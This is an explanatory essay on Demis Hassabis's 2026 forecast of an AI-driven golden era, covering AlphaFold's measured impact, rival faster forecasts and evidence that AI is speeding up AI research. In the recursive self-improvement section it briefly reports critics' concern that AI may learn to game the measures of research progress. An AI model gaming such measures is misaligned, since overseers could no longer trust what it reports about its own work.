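# Demis Hassabis's prediction of an AI-driven golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years

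## What Hassabis said and what he committed himself to

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence (AI) company DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In an interview that Fortune published on 11 February 2026, he predicted that AI, "done right", would bring a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years. By a golden era he means a period in which AI helps solve many big scientific problems. He expected AI to transform medicine and help solve the energy problem, and beyond that he saw "radical abundance" and travel to the stars. Counted from the interview, the forecast window is 2036 to 2041.

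Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million and merged it with Google Brain, its other AI research group, in 2023. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models, and Hassabis was its chief executive when he gave the interview. He also heads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, spun out of DeepMind in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that won him the Nobel. In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled pitching the plan behind both companies to investors in 2010 as two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. "Solve intelligence" meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. With the Fortune forecast, he in effect put a date on the second step.

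### The closing answer

Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, interviewed Hassabis for 45 minutes at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He made the prediction at the end of the interview. In the lightly edited transcript, Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Shontell asks for his "biggest, boldest prediction" and then suggests one, asking whether he sees "the abundance world where AI can solve all of our problems". Shontell brought up abundance first, but Hassabis had talked publicly of "radical abundance" the year before. Even so, people asked for their boldest prediction tend to give the upper end of what they believe.

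Hassabis opens his answer with two hedges and a date, "I think done right, in 10-15 years time". He then mentions the golden era and immediately adds, "That's what I hope, a kind of new renaissance." He says health "will be revolutionized" and personalised medicine will be "a real reality". In science, he says, "we'll have used these AI technologies to solve many big problems". He lists new materials and says AI will "maybe help with fusion, or solar, or optimal batteries", which he sums up as "some way of solving the energy crisis". He turns to abundance only after this, saying, "And then I think we'll be in a world of radical abundance". In that world, people would use the new energy sources to "travel the stars and explore the galaxy", which he calls "our destiny". He says "I think" six times in the answer.

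About six hours after the transcript appeared, Fortune ran a news article on the same interview, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It quotes the central sentence without "done right" and without "That's what I hope", which leaves an unqualified forecast. Neither text is a word-for-word record. The article includes a "kind of" that someone presumably cut from the transcript. But Hassabis very likely did say "done right", because editors who tidy speech do not usually add conditions to it.

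The condition is also the most consistent part of his position, though the news article alone doesn't show this. In April 2025, in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he called AGI the most beneficial technology ever invented "if it's done properly and responsibly". He repeated the condition in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, writing "if built and deployed responsibly".

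The article's headline goes further and places the renaissance "after a 10- or 15-year shakeout". Nothing in the transcript matches that. The nearest passage is about Google's own business. Shontell raised the innovator's dilemma, in which a successful company must undercut its own product, and Hassabis replied that Google had "navigated it pretty well so far". The headline also implies that the renaissance will start in 2036 at the earliest, whereas Hassabis expected the world to be in the golden era 10 to 15 years on, which allows it to start well before then.

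The two versions also give different figures for drug discovery. Hassabis said that searching for drug candidates in silico, meaning by computer, is "hundreds, thousands of times more efficient" than searching in a wet lab, where people handle chemicals and cells. He left laboratory validation and human trials out of his comparison, but Lichtenberg applies a factor of 1,000 to the drug discovery process.

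### Five claims and their dates

The answer contains five separate predictions, and they differ a good deal in how far anyone could check them.

1. Personalised medicine becomes a reality. The 10 to 15 years cover this one, since it follows directly on the dated sentence. It is partly testable. Doctors already match some cancer drugs to the mutations in a patient's tumour, so a fair test needs a threshold for how common such treatment must be, and Hassabis gave none.

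2. AI helps to solve many big problems in science. The window covers this too, because "we'll have used" looks back from a point in time and the only one on offer is 10 to 15 years away. "Many" and "big" are loose words, but scientists can write down today which problems they regard as open and important and look at the list again in 2041. They would also have to judge how much of each solution was due to AI.

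3. AI yields an answer to the energy problem. This belongs to the same sentence and so to the same window, but the sentence holds a weak claim and a strong one. AI would "maybe help" with fusion, solar power or batteries if it improved a single battery material. "Solving the energy crisis" is far more demanding, and would have to show up in the price and supply of energy.

4. The world reaches radical abundance, a state in which energy and materials are so cheap that scarcity no longer limits what people can do. Prices would show movement towards it. Hassabis set no level at which abundance begins, and no date.

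5. People travel to the stars. This is the easiest of the five to check, because either a crew has set out for another star or it has not. It too has no date.

The case for treating the last two predictions, abundance and star travel, as undated depends on reading "And then" as "after that". In speech the phrase can also mean "also", as it does earlier in the interview when Hassabis says "and then I think there'll be new devices too". If he meant that here, both predictions would fall inside the window with everything else. Two things suggest he meant "after that". The star travel depends on "those energy sources", so it has to come after the energy problem is solved. And at Stanford a few months later, McDowell records, he expected travel to the stars and the use of the solar system's resources "in the next 10, 20, 30 years", if the technology goes right. That range runs from 2036 to 2056,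 mostly past the end of the window. Lichtenberg is inconsistent about the timing, writing in one place that AI would "eventually" take people to the stars and in another that the stars might "soon" be within reach if the 15-year timeline holds.

A critic in 2041 can therefore hold Hassabis to his forecast for medicine, science and energy, but only if AI has been "done right", a condition he never defines in the interview. He does mention risks from malicious users and increasingly autonomous systems, and says that AI companies must choose between good uses and exploitative ones. His July essay is more specific and proposes a US standards body to test the most advanced models. Without some independent measure of this kind, nobody could tell whether disappointing results in 2041 meant that the forecast was wrong or that the world had mishandled the technology.

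### How the forecast has changed

Hassabis had been talking about a golden age for some time before he dated it to the late 2030s. In November 2024, he and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* that the world "may very well be on the threshold" of one, but they gave no year.

Hassabis began giving dates in 2025. In the TIME interview he described an "optimistic view" of the world 10 years ahead, so about 2035, with "maximum human flourishing" and travel to the stars. Six weeks later Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, reported on Hassabis's interview with Wired. There he said that "if everything goes well" there should be an era of radical abundance, "a kind of golden era". Of human flourishing and the settling of the galaxy he said, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030."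 Burleigh concludes that the golden era was only five years away, although Hassabis had said only that these changes would begin then. Still, 2030 was the earliest date Hassabis had given for any of this, and eight months later he gave Fortune a range of 10 to 15 years.

By contrast, his estimates for AGI moved closer. In May 2023, Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, reported his view that human-level AI might be close, in words too loose to convert to a calendar date. By the Wired interview, he said it was possibly five to 10 years away. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he still expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible, and he said much the same at Stanford that week. In October he told Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal that it would take two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted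 by Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A Chinese report of the same interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), adds an estimate from April.

| When he spoke or wrote | His estimate for AGI | Calendar years | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Could be "just a few years" away | Too vague to convert | Bove |
| Mid-2025 | Possibly in 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 | Burleigh |
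| April 2026 | Very likely within 5 years | By 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| July 2026 | "Probably only a few short years away" | Too vague to convert | Hassabis |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 | Kanchwala |

The 16 months between the two statements account for some of the fall from "five to 10" years to "two to three", but most of it is a real change of mind. The late end of his range moved six years earlier, from 2035 to 2029, and the early end moved two years earlier. His estimates between those statements are less certain than they appear in the table. The Journal gave his estimate from earlier in 2026 as three to five years, which fits the May figure, but Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer ranges from him at Davos and at a summit in India in February. It is therefore somewhat uncertain when he expected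 AGI at the time of the Fortune interview.

Hassabis's definition of AGI has become stricter. In 2024 he and Manyika defined it as a system that can do "almost any cognitive task at a human level". By July 2026 he required "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". He has also proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He calls this the Einstein Test. In an interview carried by CMSWire, he said he was sure that today's approach would be part of AGI, and unsure only whether it was "a key component or the only component".

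Hassabis's 2026 statements suggest that he did not bring the golden era forward along with AGI. The July essay says that by handling AGI safely "we can enter a new golden age of scientific discovery", and that humanity "could" reach a point where resources no longer limit progress. Neither statement has a date, and Kanchwala and 澎湃新闻 report no new date from October. Over the 18 months from the TIME interview, his forecast for AGI moved closer, while his predictions of what it would bring became later or vaguer. Star travel, for example, went from beginning in 2030 to somewhere between 2036 and 2056.

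This need not be inconsistent. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, "over a decade instead of a century". Adding a decade to AGI in 2030 gives 2040, and adding it to the October estimate gives 2038 or 2039, all inside the window. He also has a reason to expect some delay, in medicine at least. He granted in the October interview that developing and testing drugs takes time, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). If the window stands, he now expects between seven and 13 years to pass from AGI to the golden era, slightly more than his May estimate implied. That interval makes up most of the forecast period, and it is also the part he professes to know least about. In a World Economic Forum recording from Davos, where he spoke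 alongside Dario Amodei, the head of the rival AI company Anthropic, he said that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory".

### His position and his interests

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind from day to day. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist on 5 August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over operations and the Gemini models. Hassabis still heads Isomorphic and told staff he would spend more time there. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news, though Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also left that day, and the next Gemini model was already months late.

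Hassabis has a commercial stake in being believed. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻, bringing its outside capital to about $2.7 billion. A forecast that AI will transform medicine is close to a forecast that Isomorphic will succeed. Alphabet is spending on the same expectation. In the Fortune interview, Hassabis said that commercial success pays for research such as AlphaFold, which Google gave away. At Stanford he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in public and might have motives such as "raising money". The same suspicion can fairly apply to him. After telling Google's developer conference in May that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", he told Axios that he used "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists prepare.

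Some of his other statements don't sound like a sales pitch. He told the Stanford audience that ideally he would have built AGI in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it arrived perhaps 10 years later, with specialised systems delivering medical benefits in the meantime. He also said that the industry should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer "and actually cure cancer".

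Hassabis has high standing as a scientist. He trained as a neuroscientist, has spent three decades working towards AGI, and led a project that solved a 50-year-old problem in biology. By his account, most people had thought a solution was at least 10 or 20 years away. That record lends weight to what he says about AI and the early stages of drug discovery, but much less to his views on how fast power stations get built, how an economy without scarcity would work, or when anyone will leave the solar system.

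## Hassabis's case for AI as a general tool for science

Hassabis bases his forecast on a four-step argument about what scientific problems have in common. He set out most of it in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), and has repeated it since with few changes.

1. Many scientific problems are searches through a vast space of possibilities. A biologist wants the one shape that a protein takes, or a chemist wants a molecule that binds to one target in the body and to nothing else. There are far too many candidates to try in turn.

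2. A learned model can guide the search. A neural network, which is a program that picks up patterns from examples, learns which parts of the space are plausible, and the computer looks only there.

3. Some of these are root-node problems. Hassabis pictures knowledge as a tree, and solving a problem near the root opens up whole branches of research beyond it.

4. AGI would extend the method to every field. Until then, people have to find each suitable problem and build a system for it.

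The first two steps come from games. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In his Cambridge lecture *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2025) explained how such programs train. A version that knows only the rules plays about 100,000 games against itself. Those games train a second version to predict which moves are likely and which side will win. If the second version wins 55% of a 100-game match against the first, it replaces the first and generates the next set of games. After 17 or 18 rounds, within a day, the program plays better than the world champion. During a match, it explores only the lines of play its network rates as promising.

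Hassabis uses a puzzle about proteins to argue that the approach that worked for board games can also work for problems in nature. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a small protein has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Trying them all at 10¹³ shapes a second would take 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Hassabis uses a much higher figure, 10³⁰⁰ shapes for an average protein, which strengthens the point. Yet real proteins fold in milliseconds, so there must be a shortcut, and a neural network might learn it. From this he conjectures that ordinary computers can efficiently learn any pattern found in nature, because whatever has evolved and survived has some structure to learn.

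The conjecture is most convincing for things that nature already does quickly, such as protein folding. No natural process searches for a drug that hits one target and spares the rest of the body, so the speed of protein folding is not evidence of a short cut to finding one. In an interview with his Google colleague James Manyika, Hassabis said he suspects that some problems are out of practical reach for ordinary computers.

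### Which problems suit AI

In the same interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis gave three tests for whether a problem suits "the AI techniques we have today". The problem must involve a huge space of combinations and have a clear objective to maximise or minimise. There must also be enough data to learn from, or a good simulator to generate more.

Predicting a protein's folded shape meets all three criteria, but predicting how the protein moves as it works does not. The economists Mohnen and Gans (2026) write in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that this second problem has "no clean computational statement", and biologists have mostly studied it by experiment.

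| Test | A protein's folded shape | How a protein moves |
|---|---|---|
| Huge space of combinations | Yes | Yes, and larger, since the answer is a series of shapes |
| Clear objective | Yes: match the shape that experiments find | No single one: the right answer depends on what the protein is bound to and on its surroundings |
| Data or a simulator | Yes: about 170,000 known structures by 2020 | Limited: the experimental method that best captures motion suits only fairly small proteins |

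A problem can move from the right-hand column to the left if someone defines it better or collects the data, but that work is a research project in itself and has to come first.

### AlphaFold as the proof of concept

AlphaFold is Hassabis's main evidence that the argument works outside games. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly its most stable one. If so, the sequence alone should be enough to predict the shape. Biologists could read sequences cheaply from DNA, but Hill and Stein estimate that finding one structure by experiment costs $100,000 or more and takes months to years. Fewer than one known protein in 1,000 has an experimental structure.

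AlphaFold 2, the version that solved the problem in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each amino acid. It starts by comparing the sequence with related ones from other organisms. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, since a change in one often requires a matching change in the other. These paired changes help show which parts of the chain lie close together. The network was trained on known structures to turn such clues into shapes. It can also use a similar known structure as a template, but it does nearly as well without one. It then refines its draft repeatedly, through 192 steps in an example that Hassabis showed at Cambridge.

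AlphaFold fits the search argument less closely than AlphaGo does. It produces one structure and improves it, whereas AlphaGo explores a tree of possible moves. Hassabis thinks most of the searching happens in advance, because training compresses what is known about proteins into a network that can skip nearly all the wrong shapes.

AlphaFold's accuracy was tested unusually well, in a competition called CASP. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have gathered protein structures that experimenters had found but not yet published, and teams have tried to predict them blind. The main score, out of 100, is roughly the share of amino acids in the right place, and assessors treat 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. According to Hill and Stein, winning teams rarely averaged above 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. CASP's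 founder, John Moult, then said the problem was "in some sense" solved.

DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and a year later it published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, almost all those known to science. Hassabis often says that this did a billion years of PhD work in one year, since a student takes four or five years to determine one structure. The arithmetic is right, but nobody would have spent a PhD on most of those proteins. A predicted structure is also less reliable than an experimental one. In a 2024 comparison that Hill and Stein describe, Terwilliger and colleagues checked about 100 predictions against experimental structures and estimated that around 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position.

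AlphaFold 2 also leaves out much that biologists want to know. Hassabis calls its output a "static snapshot". It typically shows a protein in its default state, whereas experimenters can capture it bound to a drug molecule or embedded in a membrane. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but only in pairs, and living cells depend on cascades of interactions. No version can predict whether a drug will work. A structure helps chemists find molecules that bind to a protein, but they still need to know whether blocking that protein helps with the disease, whether the molecule is toxic and what it does in patients.

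### What AlphaFold did for later research

If protein folding was a root-node problem, AlphaFold's solution should have opened new branches of research. Hill and Stein tested this with a natural experiment. About 8% of the proteins in a curated database already had an experimental structure before July 2021, so AlphaFold added little new information about them. For the rest, it supplied the first structure. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and compared how fast the literature on the two groups grew, excluding papers that only reported structures. After the release, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, and the gap had reached 35 to 40% by 2024.

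That is good evidence that AlphaFold opened up new lines of basic research, with two reservations. First, the estimate is relative, so it would look much the same if biologists had simply moved from one group of proteins to the other without doing more work overall. Second, the 2024 estimate, taken at face value, implies that around a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins exist because of AlphaFold, but only about 2% of protein papers that year cited it. Either biologists often use AlphaFold without citing it, which Hill and Stein think possible, or something else was also drawing them to those proteins. Papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than the others, which favours the first explanation.

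In drug discovery, the branch Hassabis cares most about, Hill and Stein found no significant rise by 2024 in published experiments testing whether potential drugs bind to the newly solved proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and it excludes the many tests that drug companies never publish. They suggest this is because a protein's shape is of little use to drug developers until biologists have worked out what the protein does and whether it matters in disease. If they're right, the new basic research may lead to drugs later, but solving the root node moved the bottleneck from finding proteins' shapes to understanding their roles.

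Experimental work continued after AlphaFold. Researchers kept depositing structures in the public archive, the Protein Data Bank, at about the same rate as before, and many now use AlphaFold to help them. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they usually need a similar structure as a starting point to interpret their data. By early 2024, an AlphaFold prediction was the starting point for more than half of the structures solved this way that had no close relative among those already solved.

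Other studies report much larger gains. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million papers, patents and structures and found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than those doing ordinary work in structural biology. Innovation Growth Lab published the study and acknowledges Google DeepMind's support for it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers but describe the result as an association, and people who take up a new tool early may well be more productive anyway. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins instead of people and found that deposits rose by 41% for proteins that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence throughout, compared with those it can't predict well. Both results can be true while total deposits stay roughly flat, if work moved between laboratories and between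 proteins.

Studies disagree more sharply about whether AlphaFold leads scientists to study unfamiliar proteins. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) tracked 245,396 structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins halted after AlphaFold 2 came out. Mohnen and Gans found that the extra experiments went mostly to proteins biologists had already studied, while first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase and new kinds of fold became rarer. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Sun and colleagues describe the whole field over time. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins within the same years, which cancels out any change that affected all of them. Their result still matters for Hassabis's argument, because today's experiments are the training data for the next AlphaFold, and more data of a familiar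 kind would help it least with the proteins it predicts worst.

### From specialised systems to general ones

AlphaFold does only one task, and Google DeepMind has since built many other specialised systems, including AlphaMissense for harmful mutations and AlphaProof for mathematics. The fourth step of the argument, however, needs a system that works across fields. In May 2026 the Google executives Kohli and Matias wrote in *Gemini for Science* that a new era of discovery "won’t come from narrow, specialized models" but from general agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. That view is awkward for anyone who offers AlphaFold as the proof of concept, because AlphaFold is itself a narrow, specialised model.

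One of the general systems, AlphaEvolve, closely follows the original method. A language model writes many programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. It can work on any problem whose solution is a program that a computer can score. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution* reports Kohli's view that the evaluator matters as much as the model, because it separates brilliant ideas from hallucinations.

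Co-Scientist goes further by taking a research goal from a scientist and using a group of agents built on Gemini to propose hypotheses, review them, combine the best and write up a proposal. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) explains that the agents rank ideas in a tournament of simulated debates, scored with Elo ratings like those of chess players, and compares the approach to AlphaGo's. The most important difference is that the rules of Go determine the winner, while other AI agents judge Co-Scientist's tournament. These agents check claims against papers and databases, but they still reward the hypothesis that looks best on existing evidence. Co-Scientist therefore has a vast search space, but its agents' judgments are only a substitute for a clear objective.

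Co-Scientist's proposals need to be tested in a laboratory, and some have succeeded there. It proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and tests on cells confirmed the predictions, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs* (2026). Expert oncologists chose which proposals to test, so they deserve some of the credit, and a drug that works on cells may still fail in patients. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* describes the system as general in scope but validated only in biomedicine, with a scientist involved throughout.

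In the most recent example, from October 2026, Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026) presented in *Google Antigravity* a set of agents that finds new antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that can kill microbes, and ranks them within hours. The agents speed up the search, but someone still has to make the peptides and test whether they work. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) distinguishes fields by how easily ideas can be tested. In mathematics and programming, a system can check each idea immediately and at almost no cost, whereas in biomedicine every test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

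Hassabis's forecast may depend less on general systems than his fourth step suggests. He told Manyika that "for the next decade or so" scientists should think of AI as a tool. Human experts would supply the hypotheses, and AI would make the experts perhaps 10 or 100 times more efficient, which he thought would be enough to bring about the golden era. Co-Scientist, however, already generates hypotheses itself. A gain of 10 or 100 times also looks high compared with the one case anyone has measured closely. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that AlphaFold was associated with a 2.5% rise in papers per researcher and 5.1% per laboratory. But paper counts are a poor measure of discovery, and AlphaFold speeds up only one of the many things a biologist does.

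### How many problems are like protein folding?

AlphaFold succeeded on a problem that other people had spent decades preparing. The Protein Data Bank dates from the early 1970s, and since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish. It held around 130,000 distinct protein structures, or about $13 billion of laboratory work at $100,000 each. CASP had been running for 26 years. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson therefore conclude only that AI can unlock progress on a bottleneck "with a clear definition and existing data". They could not rule out that AI also pulls scientists towards problems of that kind and away from more important ones.

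After setting out his three tests, Hassabis told Manyika that "a lot of problems fit that description". He names fusion, weather, materials and mathematics. Weather forecasting is a good example because there are long records to learn from and forecasts can be checked every day. Mathematics is another, because a computer can check a proof. These examples show that protein folding was not a unique case, but they are much weaker evidence about science as a whole, because Google DeepMind picked them for meeting the three tests. Hassabis does not estimate how many important problems fail the tests.

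His own ambition of more than 20 years, a simulated cell on which biologists could run experiments, is one that currently fails. He expects to build it in stages, first a single chain of reactions and then perhaps a yeast cell, but he gave Manyika no date.

People can set out to collect missing data. In February 2026 The Align Foundation, a non-profit that produces data for biological AI, announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to work out which datasets and tests research on antimicrobial resistance needs. A dataset designed for AI should take far less time to build than AlphaFold's, which took 50 years. But this effort began with workshops and a call for proposals. A field at that stage in 2026 would have to collect its data, train a model and use it to make discoveries within 10 to 15 years to fit Hassabis's forecast.

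Hassabis could also reply that the three tests apply only to today's techniques. Human scientists make discoveries with little data and no agreed objective, by deciding which question to ask and which experiment would answer it. An AGI with all the abilities of the human mind could do the same. That may well be right, but AlphaFold isn't evidence for it, because people chose its problem, gathered its data and set its test.

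## The view that the change will come sooner

Some people who also expect a golden era think 10 to 15 years is too cautious an estimate. They are counting on AI that does a scientist's whole job, which is far more than AlphaFold does, and on AI that speeds up its own development.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the best-known proponent of this view. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

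### Amodei's compressed century

The 5 to 10 years begin with the arrival of "powerful AI", a term Amodei prefers to AGI. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, but it could direct people and laboratory robots. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

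He does not expect such AI to transform the world in days, because he sees five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
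4. People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
5. Physical laws set hard limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei regards only the last of these limits as absolute. Given time, AI could develop laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, design instruments to collect the missing data, and help improve the trial system. He therefore expects the other limits to constrain AI heavily at first but less over time.

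His tenfold speed-up is based on his estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are often tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks they could come at least 10 times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The successful projects were often small and neglected. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He limits his estimate to about tenfold because experiments take time and rarely work on the first try, and he is "very skeptical" that anyone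 could fit 100 years of progress into one.

Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he presents all this as educated guesswork. Some of the evidence has other explanations. The same people may keep making discoveries partly because their first success brought them money and good students. The small projects that worked reveal little about how many equally clever ones failed. He also cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle, though its measured effect so far has been on basic research, not drugs.

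Amodei's predictions are much more specific than Hassabis's. They include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, curing most mental illness, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He placed these 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036, on an "aggressive" timeline. Nobody could confirm a lifespan of 150 by then, so researchers would have to rely on biological markers of ageing. Amodei says finding trustworthy ones may be the most important step.

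Amodei has kept to this picture since. His later essay on AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* (cpwalker) reports that in February 2026 he said he was 90% confident that it would exist within ten years. But he has become more worried about the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September he urged AI companies to slow down because their models were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors.

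### The argument from numbers

In *A golden age of science is coming* (October 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith makes a more general argument based on Amodei's millions of copies. He starts from the worry that ideas are getting harder to find, so that each new discovery takes more researchers than the last. Countries can train more scientists, but the most able people tend to become scientists first. Smith cites an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of research in the US has lowered the average ability of researchers by 37 to 53%. Each generation also has more to learn before it can contribute anything new.

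An AI system that can do research on its own would remove both constraints. A company could add researchers by building data centres, and each copy would start out knowing the existing literature. Smith leaves open whether a huge number of agents could solve a single problem much faster. The agents could still work on many problems at once, and any resulting economic growth would pay for more of them.

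William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, used similar reasoning in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They noted that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimated that the total thinking done by AI was growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. This makes little difference while AI's share of the whole is small, but once it rivals the human share, the combined total grows at close to AI's rate. They concluded that a century of technological progress could follow in a decade or less. Amodei arrived at a similar figure for biology from the history of discoveries rather than from growth rates.

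Smith supports the mechanism more than the early date. Smith expects the golden age over "the next few decades", no sooner than Hassabis does, and accepts that AI may eventually run into diminishing returns. The early signs Smith lists include preliminary results from Anthropic's drug-development partnerships. Anthropic has also begun its own drug discovery, so Amodei now has the same kind of commercial stake in a medical revolution as Hassabis.

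### AI that speeds up AI research

The shortest forecasts depend on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. A company uses its best model to write code and to design and run experiments on new models, so it builds the next model sooner. That model can then take over more of the research. Progress keeps accelerating if each new model speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Otherwise, the company gets a one-off gain and the acceleration fades.

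This loop persuaded the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

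He changed his mind because of mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems within about three years. He accepts that AI has done best at well-defined problems and has shown little sign of asking deep new questions. He thinks that matters less for AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works. Persistent trial and error, combined with ideas from neighbouring fields, can achieve a lot. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A friend of his in AI research thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

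Critics replied that AI research isn't so easy to check, since somebody has to define what counts as progress and AI may learn to game the definition. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, proposes several measures that would be hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. This answers the objection reasonably well for the early stages of training, where the aim is better prediction, but less well for qualities such as scientific judgement, which nobody has a good way to score.

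The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over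 the next year.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

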